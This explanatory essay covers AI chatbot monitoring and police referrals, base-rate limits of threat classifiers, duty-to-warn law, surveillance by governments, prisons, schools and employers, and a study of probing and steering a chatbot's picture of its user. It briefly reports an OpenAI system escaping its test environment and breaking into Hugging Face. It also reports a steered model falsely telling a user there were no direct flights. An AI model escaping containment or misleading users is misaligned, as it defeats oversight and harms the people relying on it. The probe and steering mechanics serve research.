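In the Florida case, Anthropic did report the user to the police. According to the arrest report, a woman told Claude on 26 September 2026 that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office, and wrote the next day that she had a new gun. Investigators wrote that Anthropic's platform monitors for key phrases and potentially threatening content, and that her statements were severe enough to go to a human review team, which reported them.

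Deputies detained the woman at her home without incident. Court records show that she was charged with a felony on 30 September, four days after the first message, and that the court set her arraignment for 2 November. Anthropic had not commented publicly by early October, so this account of its process comes from the police. The sheriff also reported the woman's remark that she uses AI like a "diary". The charge is an allegation, and even if she wrote the message, that would not prove she intended to attack anyone.

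If the arrest report is accurate, it is hard to fault the reviewer. A named target followed a day later by a new gun is much more worrying than a violent sentence alone, even if the woman never meant to do anything. Whether she committed a crime is a separate question. According to TechSpot, Florida Statute 836.10 makes it a second-degree felony to threaten in writing to kill or injure someone or to carry out a mass shooting. The law applies only if the person sends or posts the threat where someone else can view it.

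A diary would not easily meet that condition, because nobody else would have seen the same words in a notebook she kept in a drawer. Anthropic's reviewers saw her message because the monitoring software had flagged it. If that is enough to meet the condition, the monitoring helped create one element of the offence, and a threat typed into any monitored chatbot could qualify. Prosecutors could argue that Anthropic had told her in its privacy policy that it might share her data with the police, and her lawyers could respond that she thought she was writing to a machine.

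### Referrals and government requests

From July to September 2026, OpenAI referred more than 200 cases to the police, a little over two a day. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI's announcement left out any figure for earlier quarters, the number of conversations OpenAI had checked, the countries involved, and how many referrals led to an arrest or a charge. Without these we can't tell whether 200 is a lot, whether the number is rising, or how often OpenAI's reviewers were right.

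OpenAI said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots and linked to two news reports as support. One covered a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other covered a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil whom the authorities accused of using ChatGPT to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which sent it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The farmer spent 54 days in custody before his release on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. He was therefore detained around 20 June, so OpenAI must have made this referral before the quarter it was reporting on.

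The farmer's lawyer denies that the farmer is guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what he had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. Leaving out the replies could matter a great deal, because a question about killing someone reads differently if the chatbot had just suggested a plot for a story than if it had been urging the user to calm down. Investigators who see only the user's messages are less able to judge the conversation than the reviewer who flagged it.

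In a government request for data, an agency already has a person or an account in mind and asks the company for records. A referral starts with the company, which finds something and decides to tell the police. A large number of referrals suggests that the company is searching its users' conversations, while a large number of requests suggests that investigators see chatbot records as useful evidence.

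OpenAI reports three types of data request. Non-content requests, such as subpoenas, are for information like a user's name, email address and payment details. Content requests, such as search warrants, are for what the user typed or uploaded and what the model produced. Emergency requests are made to prevent death or serious injury. The figures for 2026 come from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page.

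| Type of request | Received, July–December 2025 | Led to disclosure | Accounts disclosed | Received, January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-content | 224 | 146 | 307 | 620 |
| Content | 75 | 62 | 84 | 146 |
| Emergency | 10 | 1 | 1 | 28 |

Requests for content nearly doubled from one half-year to the next, and the other two types almost tripled. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 83% of content requests but only one of the ten emergency requests. These totals exclude US national security requests, which the government allows companies to report only in broad ranges. OpenAI gave a range of 0 to 249 for the same period.

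Reports of child sexual abuse material are also counted separately, and there are many more of them. OpenAI sent 126,597 to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the first half of 2026. US law requires companies to report such material when they find it. Hash matching can recognise known images without anyone guessing what the user intends, which makes it much more certain than predicting violence from a conversation.

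OpenAI has promised to publish a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027 with a report on the second half of 2026. Rijo notes that OpenAI has not committed to publishing referrals by country, the number of bans, or the number of chats that the software ends automatically.

### Why most flags would be wrong

OpenAI's figures don't show how often such flags are right. The following calculation uses hypothetical numbers to show why a very accurate classifier could still be wrong about nearly everyone it flags.

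Suppose a chatbot has 1.2 billion users and one in a million is planning serious violence, which makes 1,200 dangerous people. The classifier catches 99% of them and has a false positive rate of 0.1%. It therefore flags 1,188 dangerous people, along with about 1.2 million harmless ones. Its precision, the share of flagged people who are actually dangerous, is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{s r}{s r + f(1-r)} = \frac{0.99 \times 0.000001}{0.99 \times 0.000001 + 0.001 \times 0.999999} \approx 0.1\%$$

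where $r$ is the share of users who are dangerous, $s$ is the share of those that the classifier catches and $f$ is the false positive rate. About one flagged person in a thousand is dangerous. The classifier makes few mistakes about any one harmless user, but there are a million harmless users for each dangerous one.

These error rates are optimistic, and much better than those of Reflection AI's probe for cyber misuse on difficult test conversations. The calculation also counts each user only once. If the 0.1% false-positive rate applied independently to each message, a harmless person who sent a thousand messages would have a 63% chance of being falsely flagged at least once.

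Suppose a second check is just as accurate and makes its mistakes independently of the first. It would leave 1,176 of the dangerous people flagged but only about 1,200 of the harmless ones, raising precision to about 50%. Each flag multiplies the odds that someone is dangerous by $s/f$, which is 990 here. The odds start at about one in a million, rise to one in a thousand after the first check, and are roughly even after the second. A third independent check would bring precision to 99.9%.

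Independent checks would nearly solve the problem, but real checks aren't independent, because the human reviewer reads the same text that set off the classifier. A realistic murder scene from a novel, a bitter joke, or the fantasies of someone who would never act on them may trigger the classifier and also look like a plan to the reviewer. The reviewer also knows that the software flagged the conversation, which may make an ambiguous remark look more sinister.

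Suppose one in ten of the harmless people the software flags has written something that would alarm any reader. The second check would also flag all 120,000 of these people, and only about 1% of everyone it flagged would be dangerous.

| Hypothetical stage | Dangerous people flagged | Harmless people flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the classifier | 1,188 | 1,200,000 | 0.1% |
| After an independent second check | 1,176 | 1,200 | 50% |
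| After a second check that shares some of the classifier's mistakes | 1,176 | 121,000 | 1% |

A second check helps most when it uses information that the first one lacked. Reviewers at OpenAI can look at surrounding messages and past use of the account, which should settle many cases, such as that of a novelist who has been working on the same book for months. But all of this is still text that the user typed into a chatbot. The police can find out whether the person owns a gun, has a history of violence or has threatened anyone face to face, which makes them a much more independent check than the reviewer. The best check therefore comes after the company has reported the user, and a mistaken visit from armed officers can be frightening or dangerous.

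Human review also takes a lot of labor. At five minutes each, the 1.2 million flags in the example would take 100,000 hours to review, or about 55 years of full-time work for one person. A company could raise the threshold to reduce the number of flags, but it would then miss more of the dangerous people.

Lowering the threshold catches more dangerous people but also flags more harmless ones. Suppose a lower threshold catches 99.9% of the dangerous people instead of 99%, and the false positive rate rises from 0.1% to 1%. The classifier now finds 11 more dangerous people and flags 10.8 million more harmless ones, roughly a million for each. Finding 11 possible killers is worth a lot of effort, but each extra flag takes up reviewers' time and makes the important cases easier to overlook.

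The threshold for calling the police involves the same trade-off, but fewer users are affected and mistakes are more serious. Tumbler Ridge is a reason to set the threshold lower, but with a lower one OpenAI would also have reported users who had written similar things and never hurt anyone. OpenAI banned those users, so it knows roughly how many there were, and that number is one of the most useful things it could publish.

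Even OpenAI can't measure well what share of the users it reports to the police were planning an attack. If the police visit someone and no attack follows, the visit may have prevented one, or the person may never have planned one.

### Is there a duty to warn?

The lawsuits concern whether a company that sees signs of danger must tell someone. When British Columbia sued over the costs of tobacco and opioids, it relied on laws written for that purpose. It has no such law here, so it relies on ordinary California negligence law, starting with *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*.

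In that case a patient told his therapist at the university that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The therapist alerted the campus police, who briefly detained him and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and the patient killed her. In 1976 the California Supreme Court held that when a therapist determines, or by professional standards should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

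The comparison has some merit. If the plaintiffs are right, trained staff at OpenAI read the conversations and concluded there was a credible risk. They would have known something nobody else was in a position to know, and could have reported it with very little effort. But a therapist meets patients in person, often over months, and is trained to assess them. Tarasoff's killer had also made clear whom he meant to kill, but it is not yet public whether the Tumbler Ridge attacker identified anyone to ChatGPT. Sharma notes that no court has applied this duty to an AI company.

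As Jung explains, a company can follow its own rule and still be negligent if the rule is less careful than the law requires. The court would therefore have to decide whether OpenAI's internal standard was reasonable. It should judge it by what OpenAI knew in June 2025, which is hard to do fairly when everyone knows what happened afterwards.

The province also argues that OpenAI's public promises committed it to detecting and referring threats, and that it then did so carelessly. Sharma notes that this claim also has an untested element, which is whether the authorities or the public relied on OpenAI to do this. If the claim succeeds, a company that monitors its users could face more liability than one that doesn't. Jung calls this a paradox, since monitoring is what puts the company in control of the risk.

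Companies seem more likely to respond by reporting more users than by monitoring them less, because false reports mostly burden the users and the police. A company may face dozens of lawsuits if it fails to report a killer, but probably none if it reports a harmless novelist. Reporting does carry legal risk in some places, though. Jung writes that in Korea, no statute requires a private platform to report plans for ordinary violent crime, and a company that volunteers a user's conversations may have to show that there was an urgent threat to life or safety. It could face a negligence claim for not reporting a user and a privacy claim for doing so.

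Jung advises companies to decide in advance who will choose whether to report a user and how they should assess the threat's specificity, target and timing, and then to keep a record that nobody can alter later. This would let a court see whether the company ignored its own staff or made a reasonable decision that turned out badly, though it wouldn't make anyone better at predicting violence.

### Watching the models instead of the users

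Moxie Marlinspike, who created the encrypted messaging app Signal, told the economist Tyler Cowen in an October 2026 interview that AI companies were building "a machinery of mass surveillance" larger and more efficient than any before it. *Marlinspike says AI safety builds ‘a machinery of mass surveillance’* (Constantin, 2026) reports his claim that companies score all their users' activity for "badness" and pass the highest-scoring cases to human reviewers. He also said that people are drawn to confess to chatbots because the conversations feel private, when they are more like "a huge group chat".

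Marlinspike has a commercial interest here, since he runs a private chatbot service called Confer. But his description of the process is close to OpenAI's own, and checking everyone's messages this way is surveillance by the usual definition. His claim about size is plausible if we count everyone whose messages go through a classifier. The companies report only a tiny fraction of these people to the police, at least according to OpenAI's figures.

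Marlinspike's alternative is to test the models themselves for bad tendencies. Companies would train narrow models, each to recognise a single kind of bad behaviour, and use them to check the general models. Cowen asked whether this counts if the model doing the checking is also an AI, and mentioned an incident in which an OpenAI system escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Marlinspike said it does.

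This would deal with part of the Tumbler Ridge complaint. If GPT-4o did reinforce violent thinking, tests on simulated conversations might have revealed it before anyone used the model. Fixing the model would have helped every user without anyone having to read private chats. Companies already do some of this work. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists a post on detecting misalignment in its own models, dated 29 October 2026, the day before the company announced the 200 referrals.

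The main objection is that some dangers show only in what the user does. Suppose a user tells a chatbot about a plan to attack a school, and the chatbot refuses to help and urges them to talk to someone. A monitor that looks only for bad behaviour by models would not flag this conversation, because the model did nothing wrong. The Florida case may be like this, since nothing in the published account suggests that Claude behaved badly. A user can also spread a harmful project over many requests that each look innocent, and the company may notice the harm only by looking at them together.

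It is also difficult to monitor a model in use without monitoring its users, because the monitor has to read a user's request to judge whether the reply was appropriate. Companies could monitor only test conversations, but they would then miss failures that happen only with real people. They could instead have the monitor read live conversations and report only on the model, which would protect users as long as the companies kept to that rule.

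TechSpot reports that the state of Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 over harms that the state says ChatGPT contributed to, including a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. A company facing lawsuits like this one and the Tumbler Ridge cases will find it hard to announce that it will stop looking for dangerous users. Marlinspike could answer that a company that can't read its users' conversations has no warnings to ignore. This might help against a claim that the company failed to tell the police, but the plaintiffs could still argue that the product was defective.

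Better classifiers wouldn't fully answer Marlinspike either. The summary of *Moxie Marlinspike on Cryptography, Privacy, and Mass Surveillance* (Conversations with Tyler, 2026) includes his view that law enforcement should stay deliberately imperfect. This view is hard to accept when someone is about to attack a school, because almost everyone would want the police to know. It is much more persuasive for minor offences and for laws that many people think are unjust. The same system could be used in all these cases. To look for people planning an illegal protest instead of a shooting, a company would need new examples for the classifier and new instructions for the reviewers, but it would already have the accounts, the conversations and a way to contact the police.

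## Surveillance with language models by governments, employers and schools

In February 2025 OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China, whose users were working on software to find planned protests. OpenAI's *Operation "Peer Review"* (2025) describes their sales pitches for the software, called the "Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant". It would collect posts from X, Facebook, YouTube, Instagram, Telegram and Reddit and pick out discussion of Chinese politics for the Chinese authorities, especially calls to attend demonstrations about human rights in China. The users also had ChatGPT proofread claims that reports had already gone to Chinese embassies, and to intelligence agents watching protests in the United States, Germany and Britain. OpenAI could not verify these claims.

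ChatGPT mostly polished the pitches, translated screenshots that included announcements of Uyghur rights protests, and fixed bugs in the code. A different model was supposed to read the posts. The model that appeared most often in the code was Llama 3.1 8B, a small general-purpose model from Meta that anyone can download and run. OpenAI doesn't know whether anyone ever used the tool.

The account gives no sign that the operators drew on safety research. They needed a model that could read several languages and follow an instruction about what to look for. Without one, they could have searched for keywords or paid people to follow known activists. Organisers publicise their protests, so a small staff could probably have found the large ones. The model would mainly have helped to find small protests in many cities at once.

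OpenAI said the accounts had broken its rules against communications surveillance and unauthorised monitoring of individuals, according to a news item in the AI Incident Database. Neowin's *OpenAI caught Chinese accounts using ChatGPT for a social media surveillance project* describes a similar case that autumn, in which suspended users had been planning a social media "probe" for a government client. The probe would search for content that the operators considered extremist, or that concerned ethnicity, religion or politics. Neither tool ran on OpenAI's models, so the bans ended the operators' access to an assistant but didn't disable the surveillance software.

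### What ChatGPT refused, and what it edited

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that in mid-October 2025 a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister soon afterwards. The plan included fake social media accounts, and emails to Japanese politicians from people pretending to be foreign residents. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT.

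The user also had ChatGPT edit regular reports on a much larger programme of "cyber special operations" against critics of the Chinese Communist Party. Editing a report looks like ordinary office work, so it is easy to see why a model would do that but refuse to plan the campaign. The refusal made little difference to Takaichi, but OpenAI learned about the larger programme, and only because it could read what the user had pasted in. This counts against Marlinspike's view of such monitoring, because here the monitoring exposed a state's surveillance of its critics.

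According to these reports, 300 operators in one province were working on Chinese and foreign platforms, with similar teams elsewhere. They used AI to monitor and profile people, translate, write posts and keep records. They had tried DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese language models, and YOLOv8, which recognises objects in images, all on their own machines. OpenAI couldn't confirm this, but did find online activity that matched some of the other claims.

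The propaganda mostly failed. One unit counted more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of them got over 300 shares or comments. The pressure on individuals was more serious. The user described the arrest and interrogation of a young woman in China suspected of posting in support of Taiwan, and said officers had made false accusations about people to their employers and landlords. A language model could help find the targets, but the rest of the pressure depended on police powers that long predate language models.

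One tactic did make use of protective tools, the classifiers and user reports that social networks rely on to find abusive accounts. The user claimed that operators had sent abusive replies to a dissident named Hui Bo, provoked him into arguing back, and then filed thousands of complaints about his answers. OpenAI could not confirm the complaints, but by late November 2025 X had restricted his account. Operators can use this tactic without having a copy of the classifier or knowing how it works, because they only have to make an innocent person's account look abusive for the platform to penalize it.

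### Censorship before and after language models

Leaked data from China show the kind of instructions a surveillance model might receive. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) describes a 300-gigabyte dataset of 133,000 pieces of content, along with prompts for a model to rank the content and sort it into 38 categories, from culture and sport to politically sensitive subjects. China Media Project's *China's AI content dragnet* (2025) links the data to "public opinion monitoring", the Chinese industry that tracks online discussion so that officials and companies can control it. The group has analysed only a small portion of the data, and outsiders don't know who made the dataset or whether the system went into use.

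This is the same design as Google DeepMind's behavioural classifier for cyber attacks. In both, a model receives a fixed instruction and a piece of text, and outputs a category. The resemblance doesn't show that one came from the other, because giving a model a list of categories is the obvious way to sort text. Companies used software to sort spam and customer complaints long before anyone used a classifier to monitor an AI model.

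Before language models, Chinese companies censored posts with keyword filters and human censors, and some companies employed tens of thousands of censors. In *The party's AI*, a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) found that AI now does much of the censoring and can find and delete a banned post within seconds. They also reviewed more than 100 job advertisements for censors and found that companies still want people for political and cultural judgement. Chinese law makes companies responsible for censoring what their users post, which creates a market for cheap censorship, and Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell their systems to smaller firms.

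China had also shown that a state can run a brutal surveillance system without such tools. By 2017 police in Xinjiang, the home region of the Uyghurs, were using the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combined records from checkpoints, cameras, phones and home visits. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the platform's phone app for *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) and found that it treated behavior such as using a lot of electricity or avoiding the front door as suspicious. According to government files that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang during one week in June 2017, and officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", meaning the internment camps.

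These rules were crude and barely worked for detecting terrorists. The high false positive rate didn't deter officials in Xinjiang, because they were willing to lock up most of the people on the list. A better classifier matters most to an operator who faces consequences for mistakes.

### Why cheap reading matters

The platform in Xinjiang relied mainly on records of what people did. Bruce Schneier, in *AI and Spying*, calls this surveillance and uses the example of a private detective to distinguish it from spying. A detective hired to put someone under surveillance reports where the person went, whom they met and what they bought, while one hired to spy reports what the person said.

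The internet made the first kind of report very easy to produce because phones, bank cards and websites create the records automatically. The second kind still took a lot of labour. Police could easily tap a phone, but somebody had to listen to the calls. Keyword searches helped, but they are coarse and people can evade them by using other words. Schneier argues that language models remove this limit, since they can summarise a conversation, sort millions of conversations by topic and answer questions about them. An investigator could ask who has discussed a certain protest in the past month, or whether anyone told a suspect to do what he did. If someone has kept the recordings, the investigator could also ask about conversations from years ago.

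Suppose a prison system records a million 15-minute calls a year. Listening to them all would take 250,000 hours, the full-time work of nearly 140 people, and would cost $5 million at $20 an hour. If software can transcribe and read a call for three cents, processing all of them costs $30,000. If the software flags 1% of the calls, staff have to listen to 10,000 of them, which takes 2,500 hours and costs another $50,000, more than the software does.

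James Ball (2026), a journalist who worked on the Snowden documents for the *Guardian*, similarly writes in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* that the US National Security Agency gathered far more data than it could analyse in real time. Its director wanted to "collect it all", but when Congress asked for successes, the agency could show only that the programme had helped catch one person donating $8,500 to a Somali terrorist group. Ball notes that most criticism of mass surveillance assumed it didn't work as intended. Critics who relied on that assumption will need another argument if language models make the collected data useful.

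Schneier's argument is convincing about reading, but an organisation must also act on what it reads. Someone has to question the suspect, visit the house or call the parents, and language models have not made this work much cheaper. The programme that OpenAI uncovered still needed hundreds of staff. Language models therefore let an organisation choose its targets from everyone instead of from a short list of suspects, but the number of people it can act against grows more slowly than the number it can monitor.

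### Prison phone calls

Prison calls are close to Schneier's example, because American prisons already record them and prisoners know it. Securus Technologies, which sells phone services to prisons, began building AI tools from its archive of calls in 2023. Prison Phone Justice's *An AI Model from Securus Aims to Expand Phone Call Monitoring* describes one model trained on seven years of calls from Texas prisons, and a broader one that Securus has tested at locations it won't name. The software can also check video calls, texts and emails. The company's president told *MIT Technology Review* that it could detect "when crimes are being thought about or contemplated". The software passes suspicious items to human agents, who decide what to do.

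Outsiders have no way to check this claim. Securus says it has helped stop human trafficking, smuggling and gang activity, but it gave no specific examples of what the AI contributed, according to Scripps News' *AI is now screening prison communications to forecast crimes*. It has also published no error rate. Securus could check whether the calls before a discovered crime contained a warning, but there is usually no record of crimes that someone only contemplated, so it is hard to see how the company could test the model on them. Prisoners who know they are being recorded also have good reason to speak in code.

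Prisoners can make calls using another prisoner's phone code. In July 2026 LEO Technologies, a Texas company, began selling software that catches them by recognising callers' voices. The company promises in its press release that qualified staff will review every finding. As Stan (2026) points out in *New AI listens to every prison call to identify speakers*, the company also offers on its product page to check every conversation for a match with any voice sample that an agency supplies. That would include samples of a prisoner's mother or lawyer.

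US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) is looking for something similar. *ICE Plans AI Spy Tools Targeting Detainees* (Manríquez, 2026) reports that the agency has asked companies about building voice profiles from calls it has already recorded, including profiles of people outside detention who answer. ICE told one company that it had not specified how long it would keep the profiles. The agency was still gathering information and had not bought anything. The sheriff's office in New Orleans also plans to use AI to monitor the calls of prisoners in its jail, according to WRNO's *OPSO To Use AI System At Jail To Monitor Inmates' Communications* (2026).

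Voice recognition does not derive from research on overseeing AI models. The Securus model resembles a behavioural classifier but differs in its archive of calls, which no safety researcher has. Prison staff have always been able to listen to selected calls without the software, but prisoners who were not under suspicion used to be fairly safe from this because nobody had time to listen to their calls.

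Prisoners and their families may pay for the change. In October 2025 the Federal Communications Commission voted to let phone companies charge them for the cost of recording and monitoring calls. It raised its 2024 price caps by up to 83%. In state prisons, for example, the cap rose from 6 to 11 cents a minute.

### School accounts

Schools provide the best figures on false alarms. Thousands of American school districts use software such as Gaggle or Lightspeed Alert to check what students write on school accounts and devices for signs of self-harm, bullying or violence. Lurye (2025) obtained records from the district of Lawrence, Kansas, for the Associated Press investigation *Schools are using AI to spy on students*. Gaggle had reported more than 1,200 incidents there in ten months, and school officials judged almost two thirds of them to be nonissues, including over 200 that came from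 homework.

A precision of about one third is far better than the one in a thousand calculated earlier for planned mass violence, probably mainly because Gaggle looks for many kinds of trouble, and unhappy teenagers are much more common than people planning mass violence. But an alert that officials took seriously was not necessarily an emergency. Officials in Lawrence say the software has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence, which would still be a small share of the 1,200 alerts. The records also can't be used to count the students in danger whom Gaggle missed.

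Other districts have released different figures, which are hard to compare. Polk County's figure covers only alerts that reached the district's safety programme.

| District | Period | Gaggle alerts | What else is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawrence, Kansas | 10 months | More than 1,200 | Almost two thirds were nonissues |
| Polk County, Florida | 4 years | Nearly 500 | They led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations |
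| Vancouver, Washington | 1 year | Alerts about nearly 2,200 students | This was about 10% of all students |

The Vancouver figures come from Value the Markets' *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*. At the district's arts school, about one student in four set off an alert. One of them had written a short story with a mildly violent scene. Art and fiction seem to be a particular problem for this kind of software. In Lawrence, Gaggle wrongly detected nudity in a photography class's pictures and deleted them from the students' accounts. The students had to prove their innocence with copies they had kept elsewhere.

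In August 2023, a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee, whose friends had been teasing her about her tan and calling her Mexican, wrote in a school chat that "on Thursday we kill all the Mexico's". Gaggle flagged the message, and the police arrested her the same morning. According to her family, she was strip-searched and spent the night in a cell. A court then ordered eight weeks of house arrest. Gaggle's chief executive told Lurye that the school should have treated the message as a teachable moment, but a new state law required schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police. A person could have corrected the software's error by reading the conversation, but the law gave adults little discretion to do so.

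Software that monitors drafts can get students in trouble for words they chose to delete. A student journalist in West Palm Beach, Florida, learned of two classmates who had typed something threatening about a teacher and then deleted it. Lightspeed's monitoring software had already detected the text, and staff took the two students away about five minutes later.

A modern language model might well have recognised that the Tennessee girl was joking. Gaggle was monitoring schools years before ChatGPT existed, and the girl's mother blamed software that was "picking up random words and not looking at context". Software that understood context better could spare some children a great deal of harm. Without any software, teachers would still hear about some threats from other students, but they couldn't check every document, and many students' worries would stay private.

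It is not easy to find out how well these systems work. Lurye notes that the companies don't publish their false alarm rates, so the public learns them only if a school keeps count and releases the records. Nine current and former students sued the Lawrence district over the monitoring in August 2025. During the case, the district quietly replaced Gaggle with a similar product called ManagedMethods, and student journalists asked for the documents and waited months. *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit* (Schneider, 2026) reports that a federal judge found the district had not acted in good faith and ordered it to pay more than $113,000 of the students' legal fees. A jury is due to hear the main case in January 2027.

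### Workers and customers

Private employers don't have to answer public records requests, so much less is known about their surveillance. In February 2024 CNBC reported on Aware, a company that analyses staff messages on services such as Slack and Microsoft Teams. Aware named Walmart, Delta, Chevron and Starbucks among its clients, and said its archive covered about 20 billion interactions by more than three million employees. Its main product measured the mood of groups, for example after a change in company policy, and did not name individuals. A separate tool could name people who made threats or did anything else the client had listed as a risk.

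Employers could always read messages on their own systems, but few managers had time to read those of people they had no reason to suspect. As with prison calls, the software makes it practical to monitor everyone. The employer also chooses what the software looks for, which could include talk of forming a union.

Companies are doing the same with customers. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Y Combinator "Customer Surveillance" Startup*, describes Outlit, a company whose AI agents collect call logs, sales records, social media posts and pages from the websites of people's employers. The agents use these to profile a client's customers, which are other businesses, and to advise the client on how to keep them or sell them more. One founder expects every company to assign an agent to every customer "to watch their every move". Good salespeople have always kept notes like these on their most important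 customers, and Outlit wants to extend the practice to every customer.

Schneier expects advertisers to want the contents of ordinary people's conversations as well. Google once planned to use the text of Gmail messages to choose advertisements but later stopped, which Schneier thinks was almost certainly because it could learn so little from keywords. He is guessing at Google's motives, but if he is right, people's email was protected because software was bad at reading it.

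### How much safety research adds

None of these cases shows anyone using a method from research on overseeing AI. Most of the software needs only general language ability, and some of it needs even less. The model named for the protest tool was an ordinary Llama model, and the leaked prompts are instructions in plain words about what to look for. The strongest evidence that language ability is the main requirement comes from China's work on minority languages. Ryan and colleagues found that the government is paying for models that can handle Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean so that it can monitor what people say in them. DeepSeek and most other commercial models are not good enough at these languages, and companies have little reason to improve them for so few customers. The censors lack a model that understands Uyghur, and could easily tell it what to flag once they had one.

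This evidence is incomplete because sellers rarely explain how their products work. Securus could be using a published technique from a safety laboratory, and nobody outside the company would know. The protest tool is a more informative case because OpenAI saw its code, but its developers were apparently still getting it to run. People building a first version use whatever method is simplest, and have more reason to look for better ones later, when they are paying to process millions of messages.

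Some safety tools would be useful for surveillance with almost no changes. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two downloadable models that sort text according to any written policy the user supplies. OpenAI made them so that websites could enforce their own rules. A censor could supply a policy against criticism of the government, and the models could not detect that it came from a censor rather than a website. It is less clear how much these models would add to what a censor can already do, since an ordinary language model would follow the same policy, perhaps with more mistakes.

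Cheap monitoring is probably the more important contribution. Google's misuse probes are so cheap because Gemini already processes its users' messages. Someone who wants to probe emails or social media posts must first pay to run a model over them, so the saving would be much smaller. But the model could be small and wouldn't have to write an answer, and dozens of probes could share a single pass over each post. The teams in China that run open models on their own machines already have the necessary access to activations. The method of passing only doubtful cases to a larger model would also work unchanged on people's messages.

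The labelled data are harder to repurpose than the methods. Examples of violent threats or suicidal messages that a laboratory collected to protect its users could help a school or police force looking for the same things, but they would be nearly useless for finding protest organisers or union members. However, Reflection AI had a language model label its training data according to a written policy, and anyone could do this with a different policy. The 133,000 items in the leaked Chinese dataset were gathered without help from a safety laboratory.

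Safety work also creates some obstacles to surveillance, such as ChatGPT's refusal and OpenAI's bans, although neither seems to have achieved much. The campaign against Takaichi apparently went ahead without ChatGPT, and the code for the protest tool already referenced a model that OpenAI doesn't control.

General language ability therefore seems to account for nearly all of the surveillance documented so far, though safety research could make surveillance cheaper and somewhat more accurate. The saving would matter little to a school with 10,000 students, which can already afford to have an ordinary model read everything. It could matter a great deal to a government or social network with billions of messages a day, because cost determines whether software checks all of them or only a sample. Greater accuracy would have done little for people in Xinjiang, where officials were content to detain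 the innocent. In Lawrence, it would mean fewer students called to the principal's office over their homework, but the district would also find it easier to defend reading everything they write.

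## Reading and changing a model's picture of its user

Most surveillance software analyzes text because its operator has only text. A company that runs a chatbot also has the model's activations, which may contain inferences about the user. The user model is the information about the user in a language model's activations.

A chatbot probably needs some picture of its user to answer well. A ten-year-old and a physics student who ask how black holes form need different answers, and neither is likely to mention their age. But the same information could help a company profile its users. If the company can also edit that information, it can change how the model treats someone without altering the conversation.

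### The mathematics of probes and steering

A probe for whether the user is an older adult computes

$$p = \sigma(\langle x, \theta \rangle), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the list of activations at one point in the text, $\theta$ is the list of weights, and $\langle x, \theta \rangle$ is the weighted sum of the activations. The function $\sigma$ turns this sum into $p$, the estimated probability that the user is an older adult. Linear probes for misuse work in essentially the same way, so turning one into a probe for age mostly means training it on different labels.

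Steering replaces $x$ with $x + Nv$, where the vector $v$ represents a direction, such as "more like an older adult", and $N$ sets the strength of the change.

Steering changes the probe's total by a predictable amount:

$$\langle x + Nv, \theta \rangle = \langle x, \theta \rangle + N \langle v, \theta \rangle$$

Suppose the total starts at −2, which gives a probability of 12%. If $\langle v, \theta \rangle$ is 0.5, steering with $N = 8$ adds 4, raising the total to 2 and the probability to 88%. This increase follows from arithmetic alone. The model may not use the numbers that the probe picks out, so researchers also have to check whether the model's answers change.

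### A dashboard for the user model

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*. They studied LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model that is now long out of date. To train probes, they needed conversations labelled with the user's age, gender, education and social class. They couldn't find a suitable collection of real ones, so they had GPT-3.5 and the Llama model generate 13,900 conversations by role-playing each kind of user. As a check, they had GPT-4 infer the attributes of these imaginary users. Its answers matched the assigned label for 88% of the age conversations, 93% for gender and 95% for social class, but it usually couldn't tell how educated a user was.

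The researchers trained two sets of probes. For the reading probes, they added an unfinished sentence, such as "I think the age of this user is", to the end of each conversation and used the activations at its last word. For the control probes, they used the activations at the end of the user's last message, when the model is about to answer. They held out a fifth of the conversations to test the probes' accuracy.

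To test steering, the researchers wrote 30 questions for each user attribute, including one about how to style hair for a formal event. The model answered each question twice, steered once to treat the user as an adolescent, for example, and once as an older adult. GPT-4 then had to work out which answer was meant for which user.

| Attribute | Accuracy of reading probes | Accuracy of control probes | Steering success with reading probes | Steering success with control probes |
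|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 96% | 90% | 100% |
| Gender | 94% | 91% | 80% | 93% |
| Education | 96% | 93% | 87% | 100% |
| Social class | 97% | 95% | 93% | 97% |

Guessing would succeed about half the time, so steering clearly changed the answers. The control probes were slightly less accurate but better for steering, which suggests that the best direction for reading an attribute isn't always the best one for changing it. A success means only that GPT-4 could tell the two answers apart, so the success rate doesn't measure whether the difference would matter to anyone.

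In one case, the chatbot suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii. When the researchers set its picture of the user to low social class, it said there were no direct flights. This contradicted the first answer, whereas suggesting a cheaper route might have been considerate. A user who saw only the second answer would have had no reason to question it.

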